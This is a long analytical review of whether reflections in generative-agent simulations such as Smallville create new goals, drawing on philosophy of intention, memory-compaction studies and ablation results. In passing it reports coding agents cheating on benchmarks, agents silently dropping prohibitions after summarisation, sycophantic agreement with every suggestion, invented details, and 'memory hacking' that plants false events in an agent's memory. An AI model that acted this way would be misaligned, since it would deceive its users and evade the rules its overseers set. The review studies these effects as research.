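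Suppose Dolores starts arranging her shifts to avoid Bernard, but Maeve doesn't. The two women have matching descriptions, so the descriptions can't explain the difference. The textbook says that such weighting can produce measurable shifts in behaviour over time, and it concludes that "the persona is not a reliable anchor for behavior". But it gives no results and leaves students to measure the shifts. They would need many runs, because two agents in the same cafe soon have different conversations, and therefore different memories, whatever the formula.

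### When a habit gets a motive

So far, reflections have helped agents act on goals they already had and given some of those goals a larger place in their plans. A stronger argument that reflections create goals starts from the change in wording from "Klaus does research" to "Klaus is dedicated to research". A habit tends to last as long as the circumstances that produced it, while someone dedicated to an activity will look for ways to continue when circumstances change. If the model plans Klaus's actions to fit the new description, he may become dedicated to research because the reflection described him that way.

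Self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1965, describes something similar in people. EBSCO's reference article *Self-perception theory (SPT)* gives its two postulates. The first is that people learn about their own attitudes and emotions partly by observing what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. The second is that they rely on such observation to the extent that their internal cues are weak or unclear. A woman who notices that she has cycled to work all winter may conclude that she must love cycling, but she doesn't need to observe her behavior to know that she has a toothache, because the pain is a clear internal cue.

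The model that writes Klaus's reflections is always in the cyclist's position. It has no access to how Klaus feels about gentrification, because there is only text. It infers a motive from numbered, third-person statements about him, much as a stranger would.

The closest thing Klaus has to an internal cue is a seed phrase, which states directly what he cares about. Greenwald (1975) compares self-perception theory with the theory of cognitive dissonance, on which people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them. If an experimenter reminds people of their original attitude, dissonance theory predicts that it will change more, while self-perception theory predicts that it will change less, because people with a clear cue needn't infer their attitude from their behaviour. Greenwald doubted that experiments could decide between the two theories in people. Self-perception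 fits generative agents better, since nothing in their architecture corresponds to discomfort. If the parallel holds, reflections should stay close to the persona when the search returns seed phrases and drift further from it when the search returns only events, which anyone with the logs could check.

Bem's mention of circumstances is just as important. If the cyclist remembers that her car was at the garage all winter, she shouldn't conclude that she loves cycling. The relevant circumstance for Klaus is his deadline, which Park and colleagues mention when they explain planning. The deadline would give the model a good reason not to infer dedication, but a search for what he is passionate about may well not retrieve it.

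Self-perception theory therefore explains how an unsupported motive could get into Klaus's record, but it doesn't show that the motive then commits him to anything. For example, the cyclist may decide that she loves cycling and still take the bus when it rains.

### What an intention has to do

Michael Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives a useful account of what commitment involves. Bratman, a philosopher of action, wrote partly with the design of artificial planners in mind and explains intentions by their roles in planning, so his account is easy to apply to a program.

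His example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he has it, he can stop deliberating about when to go home, and his wife can arrange to meet him. He then has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. His intentions also rule out some options. He has arranged to see an old friend in the afternoon, so he can't take the afternoon limousine and has to choose between a cab and a bus. When the time comes, the intention controls what he does. If he plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one.

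An intention also resists reconsideration. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre and learns on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. Had she known earlier, she might have chosen the quartet. But reopening the question takes time and may upset other arrangements, and if those drawbacks outweigh the gain, it is reasonable for her to carry on. Bratman thinks people usually don't deliberate about whether to reconsider, but rely on habits that make sticking with the plan the default.

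Bratman's account explains well why generative agents need plans. When Park and colleagues had the model choose Klaus's next action using only his background and the time, he ate lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1 p.m., because nothing had settled when he would eat. With a plan, he ate once, worked on his paper from 1 p.m. and took a walk at 3 p.m. The program also fills in plans the way Bratman says people do, with a rough outline of the day in advance and the details only shortly before they are needed.

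The table compares Klaus's reflection with one of his plans on each of Bratman's roles.

| What an intention does | The reflection that Klaus is dedicated to his research | The plan to read and take notes at his desk for three hours from 9 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Settles a question | No. He could be dedicated and still take the morning off | Yes. It fixes the place, the time and the activity |
| Resists reconsideration | Only in the sense that it stays on file | Yes. He carries on unless the model decides that he should react to something |
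| Raises problems about means | Only if it reaches a planning prompt | Yes. The program has the model break it into smaller steps |
| Rules out conflicting options | Weakly, by making some options look less like Klaus | Mostly. He can't be at the cafe at the same time |
| Controls conduct when the time comes | No. It has no time attached | Yes. At 9 a.m. he starts reading |

Klaus's reflection falls short of an intention on Bratman's view, mainly because it is one retrievable text among many. A prompt may or may not include it, and when it does, the reflection is one consideration alongside the deadline, the weather and Maria's invitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that, for Bratman, having settled on doing something is more than having one further consideration in its favour. At its most influential, the reflection works like a strong desire, and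 even a person's strongest desire need not be an intention, because it need not involve any commitment to act.

Defenders of the creation argument should point to the summary. A reflection that gets into it goes from being one text among hundreds to heading the prompt whenever Klaus plans, reacts or talks. A general statement in that position could serve some of the functions of an intention. Rajiv Patel, a painter who missed Isabella's party, said he was focusing on his upcoming show and had no time for Valentine's Day plans. Whether that focus came from his seed description, a plan or a reflection, it ruled out an option, much as Bratman's filter does. The statement "Klaus is dedicated to his research" could keep him away from parties in the same way.

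This is a good point, and it means the table is too harsh on reflections that reach the summary. But the program rebuilds the summary regularly, and the model doesn't have to keep any sentence from the previous version. Klaus could be dedicated to research on Wednesday morning and to social justice by Wednesday night, with no record that he changed his mind. The only thing that makes a reflection resistant to reconsideration is its chance of being retrieved again.

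A search of the memory stream can miss plans, just as it can miss other memories. When an interviewer asked about the Valentine's Day party, Tom said he wasn't sure there was one, but that if it was happening, he needed to discuss the election with Isabella there. The search had returned his plan for the party but not his memory of hearing about it. Bratman requires a person's plans to be consistent with one another and with the person's beliefs, but Tom answered without the belief his plan depended on. Plans direct an agent's conduct because the program carries them out at the scheduled time, and it has no comparable step for reflections.

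The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of alternatives to Bratman's theory, on which intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. On these views, a self-description could be part of an intention if it concerned the future. "Klaus is dedicated to his research" describes his character, not what he will do. "Klaus will go to the library on Saturday" would be a much better candidate, and *CityReal*'s reflections come close to that form because they include an implication for future behaviour. Other philosophers hold that intending to do something means already being on the way to doing it. Klaus would then have intended to finish his paper from the moment he started writing, and the reflection would only describe an intention he already had.

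The argument that reflections create goals is strongest where a habit and a commitment would lead to different plans. For Klaus, that happens when he hands in his paper. If the deadline was driving him, he should then spend less time at the library, whereas a commitment created by the reflection should lead him to look for a second topic. A fair test would run him past the deadline many times, with and without the reflection, and count the second papers. Even a clear difference wouldn't make research a new goal in the strict sense, because anyone could trace it to the hours he had already put in. But it would show that the reflection led him to keep doing research after the assignment ended, which is much more than restating his persona. The Smallville simulation didn't test this, because it ended after two days, while Klaus was still writing the first paper.

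## Where content beyond the persona can enter

Klaus was doing research from the beginning, so a reflection that kept him researching after his deadline would still extend an old goal. Other agents might suggest a goal he lacked at the beginning, or the language model might make one up. An old goal might also change a little each time the model rewrites its summaries, until it is hard to recognise.

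### Interests picked up from neighbours

Isabella began with a plan for the Valentine's Day party, and other agents soon suggested ideas for it, including a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event. Park and colleagues say these ideas didn't fit her interests or character, but she rarely said no. When an interviewer later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it and had been exploring ways to promote creativity and innovation in her community. Park and colleagues conclude that other agents' interests had shaped hers over time.

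"Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior" does not identify who suggested the Shakespeare reading. The obvious candidate is Ayesha Khan, whose senior thesis is about the language of Shakespeare's plays. Isabella's remark about innovation may similarly come from the suggested networking event. If so, she adopted both interests from what other agents told her.

Her answer is weaker evidence than it looks because the question was leading. An agent who agrees to almost every suggestion will probably also agree that she likes literature. Asking her about a subject no one in town had mentioned, such as astronomy, would have shown how much of her enthusiasm was politeness.

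Klaus got a more open question, about what inspired him most in life at the moment. He first mentioned his research projects and creative writing, then said he was interested in "the intersection of local politics, medication development, and mathematical patterns in nature" and fascinated by two other residents' enthusiasm for art. The list is odd for a sociology student who otherwise talks mostly about gentrification, but most of it matches what other people in Smallville care about.

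| What inspires Klaus | Plausible source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | Ayesha Khan, or Klaus himself | He praises her ideas for creative writing workshops, but also lists writing among his own interests |
| Local politics | Sam Moore | He has heard that Sam may run for mayor |
| Medication development | John Lin | John's seed description has him trying to make medication easier to get |
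| Mathematical patterns in nature | Wolfgang Schulz, in part | Maria says Wolfgang is interested in mathematical music composition |
| Abigail's art project | Abigail Chen | Klaus names her, and she works on art and animation |
| Art and community involvement | Jennifer Moore | Klaus names her |

Some of these matches are loose. John wants customers to get their medicine more easily, which is not the same as developing medicines, and there is no published conversation between him and Klaus. Wolfgang could be the source of the mathematics but not of nature. However, when *Affordable Generative Agents* reran the town, Klaus again took up mathematics and nature, and planned to discuss them with Carlos, Giorgio and Ayesha. It would be surprising for the model to invent the same topic in both runs, so the source is more likely another resident's seed description, which stays the same from run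 to run.

These borrowed interests are hardly goals in the planning sense. When the interviewer asks Klaus what his interests are, he mentions writing, research, gentrification and different points of view, but not politics, medicine or mathematics. His account of a typical weekday includes the library, lunch and a walk in the park. Even in his answer about inspiration, he relates the art and community work to the gentrification of low-income communities. His plan to exchange research tips with Ayesha and Wolfgang over lunch comes closest to a borrowed goal. Wolfgang suggested the lunch, but it serves the research Klaus was already doing, so it is a sub-goal.

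It is also unclear whether reflection contributed to Klaus's answer. Park and colleagues include the question among those meant to test what agents learn from higher-level inferences, but they don't publish the memories the program retrieved for it. Ordinary retrieval could have produced the same list of subjects. A search for what inspires Klaus might return one conversation about the election and another about mathematics, and the model may have written of their "intersection" only because it had to fit both into a sentence.

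Reflection could give Isabella a new motive by treating her agreement as interest. Suppose the memory stream records that she discussed a Shakespearean reading and said it was a great idea. If the model infers that evening that she is interested in literature, that inference could influence her plans long after the party. But she said much the same about the networking event, which suggests she was only being polite.

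### An agreeable language model

Isabella's willingness to accept suggestions probably came from the language model rather than from her persona. Park and colleagues suspect instruction tuning, which is training that adjusts a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. They noticed the same politeness in Mei Lin, who often greeted her husband formally, asked about his day, and ended the conversation with "It was good talking to you as always."

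They describe these only as possible effects, and they didn't run Smallville on an untuned model for comparison. If they are right, an adopted goal can have two sources. For example, Ayesha supplied the idea of a Shakespearean reading, and the model's training would have made Isabella likely to accept it. With a less agreeable model, Isabella might have rejected the idea and never said she was interested in literature. A count of adopted goals would therefore partly measure how agreeable the model is.

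Later work suggests that the model's own tendencies may matter more than what agents pick up from one another. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created 1,238 simulated agents from respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll. Each agent had an assigned position on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. The agents argued about subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age in 3,895 conversations. After each conversation, the model summarised the discussion and its estimated effect on the agent's values, and the summary went into that agent's later prompts.

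Another language model then judged which values each agent had expressed. The table gives the results under the stricter of two scoring rules.

| Model | Personas that expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations | Personas whose values shifted over repeated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

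More than half of the personas did not express their assigned values at the outset, when memory held almost nothing to reflect on. In a smaller test with 82 personas, Atif and colleagues removed details such as age, country and religion and left only the assigned values. The share that expressed those values rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. The two larger models may have been inferring values from the demographic details and giving those inferences more weight than the assigned values.

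Isabella's neighbours may still have influenced her. The simulated people averaged only about six conversations each, mostly with strangers, and basic values are probably harder to change than an interest in literature. The drift measure also compares the first two conversations with the whole history, including those two, so it would understate a late change. All three models are much weaker than today's strongest, which may follow personas more closely.

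Still, the result shows how a goal can depart from the persona before reflection starts. Suppose a designer writes that a farmer cares most about self-expression, but the model has him argue for security from the first conversation. If he then plans to stockpile grain, that goal comes from neither his persona nor any event. As with John's unprompted morning run, a later reflection that the farmer values security would look like a generalisation from his record.

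### Details that no one supplied

The model also adds facts to agents' memories. Isabella knew that Sam Moore was running for mayor and said so in an interview, but she added that "he's going to make an announcement tomorrow". Park and colleagues found that she and Sam had never discussed an announcement. Yuriko's mistake about Adam Smith can be traced to her neighbour's famous namesake, whereas the announcement is just something that candidates tend to make. *Affordable Generative Agents* mentions a similar mistake in the original architecture, in which Klaus occasionally took Isabella, who runs the cafe, for a fellow student.

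Complete fabrications were rare in Smallville. Of 453 answers about whether agents knew of one another, six (1.3%) were hallucinated, and none of the agents who said they knew about the party or Sam's candidacy had made it up. But these counts would miss Isabella's mistake, which was to add an invented announcement to her answer about the candidacy. Someone had told her about the candidacy, so a check for that conversation would mark her answer correct.

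An invented detail like this could lead to a new goal in a few steps:

1. The program retrieves a real conversation in which Isabella heard that Sam is running for mayor.
2. The model writes a reflection that she is looking forward to his announcement tomorrow, and cites the conversation.
3. The next morning the program retrieves the reflection, and the model plans for her to close the cafe early and attend.

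Attending the announcement would be a new goal in the strict sense, but it would be hard to spot because the reflection cites a conversation that took place. Park and colleagues report no such case. Their examples of embellishment come from interviews, but the same model writes the reflections, so it could embellish those too.

Once a goal like this exists, it can spread to other agents without any further invention. If Isabella invites Maria, Maria's goal is adopted, because it traces back to a recorded invitation. A researcher who studied only Maria would conclude that her goal came from a neighbour and would never learn that the announcement didn't happen. Someone could also plant a false event on purpose. Park and colleagues warn of "memory hacking", in which a carefully crafted conversation convinces an agent that something happened when it didn't. A goal planted this way would also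 be adopted, because the conversation is in the record.

*Affordable Generative Agents* has the best evidence on how often the model comes up with activities of its own. It ran a three-agent version of the town repeatedly and kept a running count of the different types of activity. After many runs, the agents stopped producing new types, and their activities closely matched their profiles. The randomness in the model's output mostly changed how it described an activity, not which activity it chose.

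This is fairly strong evidence that the model doesn't constantly invent new pursuits. But it comes from repeated runs of one small town with a fixed cast, so it can't show what would happen to agents who lived longer and met more people. The evidence is also based on counts of activities rather than goals.

The variety increased when the program inserted randomly chosen memories into the prompts, a technique that *Affordable Generative Agents* calls mind wandering. One of these memories was that a toilet was idle. The model generated the thought that Isabella wanted to clean it, and added the cleaning to her plan so that the toilet would be ready for her party guests. The activity was new and its trigger had nothing to do with the party, but the model still made it a sub-goal of the party.

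### Goals that change as the model rewrites them

Long-running agents often rely on compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of a long history with a summary to keep working. When the history gets too long again, the model summarises the old summary along with whatever has happened since. After enough rounds, the agent has a sanitised, generic version of its past, a result Du calls "summarization drift".

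Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, illustrate this with a hypothetical user who likes mildly spicy food. One rewrite turns this into liking spicy food, and another into loving very spicy food, until the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. The example shows the mechanism and is not an experimental result. It shows a distorted goal because each version derives from the one before. The preference has become stronger and lost a qualification, but it is still about spicy food. A new goal, such as wanting to open a restaurant, would not derive from an earlier version, so exaggeration could not explain it.

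The step from "dedicated" to "highly dedicated" in Klaus's reflection tree is a real, if mild, case of such distortion.

Lam and colleagues also propose a way to measure drift. Like the relevance score in Smallville's search, it uses the cosine between two vectors, here E(M) for the current memory and E(K) for a faithful record:

drift = 1 − cos(E(M), E(K))

If each rewrite adds at most ε to the drift, then T rewrites add at most T × ε. If the program corrects the memory against the original record every N rewrites, and each correction removes nearly all of the accumulated error, the drift stays below roughly N × ε, however long the agent runs. With an ε of 0.01, the drift could reach 1 after a hundred uncorrected rewrites, but correcting the memory every ten rewrites would keep it to about 0.1. Lam and colleagues leave testing whether real agents behave this way to future experiments.

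The formula is also a poor guide to whether a goal has changed. "Likes mildly spicy food" and "loves very spicy food" describe the same subject in similar words, so their vectors may well be close together, even though only the second would lead an agent to the ghost peppers. A single number also doesn't show whether a goal has grown stronger or is entirely new.

### What repeated summarising does in experiments

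Measurements of compaction mostly come from agents that do office work or write software, and they mainly show goals and instructions disappearing. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) hid 20 unusual project requirements in an 88-turn conversation, such as a client's veto on a particular database. The model retained 91% of them after one compaction, 62% after two, and 46% after three. The later summaries were also much shorter relative to the original, so the figures combine the effects of repeated compaction and heavier compression.

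The model then carried on with its defaults without indicating that anything was missing, which matters more for new goals. Those defaults come from training, so losing an instruction can make room for something the record never contained. Suppose John Lin's seed description said that he wanted to keep his pharmacy small. If the model dropped that phrase from a summary, it might fall back on the general idea of a shopkeeper it learned in training and give him a new goal of opening a second branch.

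Some kinds of instruction are easier to lose than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints. About 81% survived compaction, but the model dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as instructions about what to build. This is probably because an agent can recover what it was asked to build from the code it has already written, but can't recover a prohibition that way. For a generative agent, this suggests that Isabella's party, with its decorations and invitations, would survive summarising better than a line in her persona about never working on Sundays, though nobody seems to have tested this.

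Misbehaviour that follows compaction may have another cause. In the same paper's benchmark tests, the first summary typically dropped about one of the three rules against cheating. But the agents had started cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case analysis of a coding agent, links a change in the agent's behavior to the loss of one of its earlier decisions in compaction. This is good evidence that such a loss can change behavior, but a case analysis can't show how often it does.

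A summary can also lead an agent to keep pursuing a goal it has already achieved. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested a model at points just after its history had been compacted. The model chose its next action 24 times each from the summary, a truncated history of the same length, and the full history. When the right move was to stop, the model kept acting more often if it had only the summary. The experiments don't fully separate the possible causes, which include missing information and a distorted account of progress.

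This is a good reason to test Klaus's dedication by counting second papers rather than hours at the library. If he keeps going to the library after handing in the first paper, he may be committed to research, or the program may have failed to retrieve the record that he finished the paper.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed measurements of damage from rewriting in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve every time without any memory. The model then wrote lessons from these same puzzles, using the correct solutions, and revised its lessons after each one. After ten rounds, its accuracy had fallen to about 54%. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body of the paper shows that this is the share it still solved.) When the model instead wrote its lessons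 from all the puzzles at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

The experiment was repeated ten times with 33 puzzles that the model had solved at least once without memory. Average accuracy was 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. The drop from the first pass to the tenth is the most convincing result, because choosing puzzles the model had already solved without memory slightly inflates the no-memory figure.

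One cause was that the model dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. This could also distort a goal. For example, "Klaus reads about gentrification for a paper due this week" might become "Klaus reads about gentrification" and then "Klaus loves reading". But Zhang and colleagues measured how many puzzles the model solved, so their figures don't show how often goals are distorted.

Their comparison of ways to update memory is more directly relevant to Smallville. The table shows accuracy after 400 steps on a stream of similar puzzles.

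| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but never rewrote them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Smallville's reflections are most like the second row, since the program never overwrites them but the model may read earlier ones when it writes new ones. Smallville should do better than that row suggests, because it also keeps the original observations, and a search can still return them. Lam and colleagues list the Smallville study as an example of recursive summarisation, which is fair for reflections built on other reflections, although these never replace the original observations.

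The short summary at the top of an agent's prompts is fairly safe because each rebuild starts from retrieved memories, so an exaggeration in Monday's summary doesn't automatically carry over to Tuesday's. The running summaries in *Affordable Generative Agents* are more likely to carry exaggerations forward because each one builds on the last.

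## What changes when reflection is removed

Removing an agent's reflections is the most direct way to find out what they do. Park and colleagues did this in 2023 by interviewing the Smallville agents with and without access to their reflections. More recent studies have removed reflection from agents that play games, trade shares or set up engineering simulations, but those agents get their goals from their instructions.

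### Five sets of answers to the same questions

Park and colleagues ran the full system for two game days and then asked each agent 25 interview questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to unexpected events, and reflections. The model answered every question four times, with less of the agent's memory stream each time: all of it, then no reflections, then no reflections or plans, and finally none of it. A crowdworker watched a replay of the agent's two days, read its memory stream, and tried to write a fifth answer in its voice.

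The researchers then recruited 100 evaluators online. Each evaluator watched a replay of one randomly chosen agent and could consult its memory stream. The evaluator then saw one question from each category with all five answers, and ranked the answers from most to least believable.

Park and colleagues turned the rankings into scores using TrueSkill, which extends the Elo rating system used in chess to contests with more than two players. The five conditions are the players, and each ranking counts as a match. A condition's rating rises when it places above others, and it rises more if those others have high ratings. The standard deviation measures how uncertain the rating is.

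| Condition | Rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 | 0.72 |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 | 0.70 |

Every difference between two conditions is statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents with no memory.

It isn't obvious whether three points is a large gap. TrueSkill estimates the chance that condition A ranks above condition B as

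P(A above B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

where μ is a condition's rating, σ is its standard deviation, Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve, and β is how much a player's performance varies from match to match. Park and colleagues don't report β. The standard value is about 4.17, and they probably used it, because their five ratings average about 25, the standard starting point. On that assumption, evaluators would prefer the full system's answer to the one without reflections about 69% of the time, and to the one without any memory about 93% of the time. Reflections therefore made a real but moderate difference, since the answer without them would still win three times in ten.

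The 93% is a better guide to the gap between the full system and the agents with no memory than the eight standard deviations Park and colleagues report. Their figure sounds far larger, but they divide by the uncertainty of the ratings, which shrinks as more evaluators take part, regardless of how much the answers vary.

Removing reflections lowered the rating by 3.01 points, and then removing plans lowered it by another 1.24. No condition kept reflections while removing plans, so these results don't show whether reflections matter more than plans.

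### Maria's gift for Wolfgang

Park and colleagues illustrate the value of reflection by asking Maria Lopez what she might get Wolfgang Schulz for his birthday. Without her reflections, she said she didn't know what he liked, although the two had talked many times. With her reflections, she said confidently that he was interested in mathematical music composition, and suggested books on composition or some special software.

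The conversations were in Maria's memory stream both with and without reflection, so the model could in principle have worked out Wolfgang's interests from them. But without reflection, it had no single sentence stating those interests that a search could find. Reflection seems to have supplied one.

The reflection made Maria's answer much better, but it didn't give her a goal. The interviewer supplied the idea of a gift, and the reflection is a generalisation about Wolfgang. His interest in composition was his own and may well go back to his seed description. If Maria had then bought the book, that would have been a sub-goal of giving him a present he liked.

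Reflections don't always help this much. Klaus Mueller was asked the same question about Ayesha Khan, presumably with his reflections available. He knew that her thesis was about Shakespeare's language, and when asked what she might like to read, he suggested literary criticism or Shakespeare's poetry. But for her birthday he could only think of something that reflected their shared interests, "like a book".

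### Why the interviews can't show where goals come from

All the versions of an agent answered from the same two days of memories, which the full system had produced with reflection switched on. Suppose a reflection on the first evening gave John Lin the new goal of learning to sail. The next day, he plans to ask about boats at the bar and does so, and the program records both the plan and the conversation. When an interviewer later asks John about his interests, the version without reflections can still retrieve both, so it too says that he is interested in sailing. The ablation would show no difference, even though a reflection had created the goal.

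Park and colleagues chose this design because re-running the town for each condition would have led the simulations into different states and made the answers hard to compare. They add that their results are probably conservative, because agents that had lived without reflections would not have followed the same path. That is plausible for believability, since such agents would have had less coherent lives to talk about. But the interviews don't give even a conservative estimate of how reflections affect goals, because the researchers removed reflections only after any such effect had taken place.

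Believability is also an awkward measure of whether reflection creates new goals. An evaluator who has watched John serve customers for two days may find "I love helping people" more believable than a sudden interest in sailing. A version of John that only repeated his seed description could therefore rank above one that developed a new goal.

Few of the questions are about goals. The five on plans ask what the agent will be doing, or will have just finished, at a particular hour. Four of the five on reflections are about someone else: what book they would like, what gift to give them, how to compliment them, and whom the agent would spend time with. Only two questions, about what inspires the agent and what its interests are, come close to asking what it wants. Park and colleagues publish one rating per condition across all categories, so readers can't tell whether reflections affected those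 two answers.

Park and colleagues never ran the town without reflection, but later accounts sometimes overstate what the ablation tested. Du's survey reports that without reflection the agents declined from coherent planning over several days to repetitive, context-free responses within 48 simulated hours, which Park and colleagues could not have observed. The repetition they do describe, Klaus eating lunch three times, came from prompting the model without plans.

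### Reflection as a way of doing better at a task

Many newer systems use "reflection" in a different sense, which goes back to *Reflexion* (2023). In that method, the model turns a success or failure signal from one attempt at a task into a short written summary, which it reads before the next attempt.

*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, distinguishes reflection that relies on the model's own knowledge from reflection that uses feedback from the environment. Smallville's reflections are the first kind, because Klaus gets no feedback from the town on whether he is right to think himself dedicated. *Reflexion* uses feedback, which requires a standard of success, so someone has already set the goal before the model starts to reflect.

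#### A donation game

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents prompted to maximise their own long-term payoff. In each round, the program pairs a donor with a recipient it will never meet again. The donor can give up 1 unit so that the recipient gains 5. The recipient then posts a public message about what the donor did, which later partners can read. A donor can therefore benefit from giving, but only through its reputation. When the game has no fixed end, everyone giving and everyone refusing are both stable outcomes.

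In this setup, the model reflects by reviewing all its information and writing notes on how best to pursue its payoff. The program keeps these notes for later rounds. In the ablation, the model has no notes and acts on the current situation and the public messages. The table shows the share of rounds in which donors gave, averaged over five runs.

| Model | With reflection | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|
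| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning models can do without reflection, while weaker ones need it to avoid constant defection. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 fit this account, but Gemini Flash-Lite doesn't, since it became much more generous without reflection. All three models' results with reflection varied a lot between runs, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. The strong models may have lost less than the others in the ablation because they work through a problem before answering, whether or not the program keeps notes.

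Kimi-K2 had the same goal in both conditions, because the prompt told it to maximise its own payoff in both. Its switch from mostly giving to never giving seems to reflect a change in whether it pursued a good reputation as a means to that goal.

A change in behaviour after reflection is removed is weak evidence of a change in goals, because an agent can act differently while pursuing the same goal. Zhu and colleagues varied the discount factor, which sets how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with one now. According to DeepSeek's printed notes, at 0.1 the immediate saving outweighed any damage to its reputation, and it refused to give. At 0.5 and 0.99, the loss from a bad reputation outweighed the saving, and it gave. Someone who saw only the donations might say that the agent had become kinder, although it was maximising the same quantity each time.

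#### A share portfolio

*AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns how to use its memories while it manages a portfolio of ten stocks. Reflection in this system means diagnosing a performance problem. At intervals, the model reviews a batch of recent decisions, explains why they went well or badly, and adds the explanation to the next prompt. If results stay poor, it can also write a new rule for retrieving memories.

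The score is the Sharpe ratio, which measures returns relative to how much they fluctuate. It averaged 2.13 with reflection and 1.68 without, over five runs each, but the runs varied so much that the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.384). The results are clearer on a second task, sending customer-support tickets to the right team, where accuracy was 84.0% with reflection and 71.1% without.

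Xu and colleagues also ran a control in which each prompt included a reflection from a different part of the same run. These reflections matched the real ones in style and length but did not fit the situation. The score fell to 1.54, which Xu and colleagues describe as marginally better than having no reflection, although the score without reflection was higher, at 1.68. The benefit of reflection therefore doesn't seem to come from extra text alone. It might come from extra information, because the reflection step received data on market conditions that the prediction component did not.

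In one run, reflection produced a new way to pursue an existing goal. After a loss in a falling market, the model's output identified memories from rising markets as misleading. The model later generated a rule that retrieved only memories from similar market conditions, and the average reward rose from 0.19 to 0.38. The designers had not included this rule in the initial set, but it served the system's original goal of improving returns.

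#### Fluid-flow simulations

In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) tested agents that set up engineering simulations from a written description. Reflection in their study is a line in the prompt telling the model to check its files and script before it runs the simulation software. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 106 of 110 fluid-flow problems both with and without this instruction.

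Telling the agent to check its work made little difference, and Shi and Zhang's explanation is that current models already do this without being told to. The number of practice runs mattered much more. The agent solved 79 problems when it could run the software at most twice per problem, just enough for a typical simulation with no repairs, and 106 when it could run it up to ten times. However, the instruction had little room to help because only four problems were left to solve.

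One of the three studies removes notes on strategy, another removes diagnoses of poor performance, and the third removes an instruction to double-check. None removes a description of who the agent is and what it cares about, which Smallville reflections often contain. The studies can show whether reflection helps an agent reach a goal, but not whether reflection would replace that goal, because the researchers had fixed it.

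The 2023 result may depend on the model. The model behind Smallville could process only a small part of an agent's history at once. A current model could probably process all of Maria's conversations with Wolfgang in one prompt and suggest a suitable gift without a stored reflection. Repeating the interviews with such a model would show how much of the three-point gap remains.

### An experiment that would answer the question

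To find out whether reflections create goals, researchers would have to run simulations without reflection, instead of only removing reflections when they interview the agents. Simulations with and without reflection would diverge, as Park and colleagues feared, but this matters less if there are many runs. Researchers would compare how often each kind of goal appears, which doesn't require the same events to happen in both conditions.

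Several studies have partly tested what changes when reflection is removed. *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2025) tested a version of its game-playing agents without reflection and measured, among other things, the variety of activities they chose. *PAVE* (2026) re-ran a town of generative agents with components removed, five times per condition. *E2SIM* (2026) saved a simulation at day 60 and continued it for 14 days in matched versions that each lacked one component, but ran each version only once.

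For Smallville, researchers could run the town until just before the first round of reflection, save its state, and continue from there under different conditions:

| Condition | Seed description | Reflections available to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Full | Its own |
| Hidden | Full | None, though the program still writes and stores them |
| Swapped | Full | Those of the same agent in a different run |
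| No persona, normal | Name and age only | Its own |
| No persona, hidden | Name and age only | None, though the program still writes and stores them |

Hiding the reflections from the model during planning is better than not writing them. If the same goal appears in a hidden reflection and in the agent's plans, the reflection can't have caused the plan, so the researchers could measure how often the two agree simply because they draw on the same memories. The swapped condition uses Xu and colleagues' control to test whether a reflection has to fit the agent's own history to have an effect.

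An agent without a persona has nothing to restate, so its goals must come from events, other agents or the model's training. These agents would need a separate starting point, since a persona influences plans from the first morning. It would also be best to remove the personas of only a few agents per run, because there would be few interests to adopt if nobody in town had a persona.

The researchers would then need people to code the goals without knowing which condition they came from:

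1. Coders read only the agent's plans and actions, and list the goals that those plans serve.
2. For each goal, they search the seed description and the memory stream for the earliest record that contains it.
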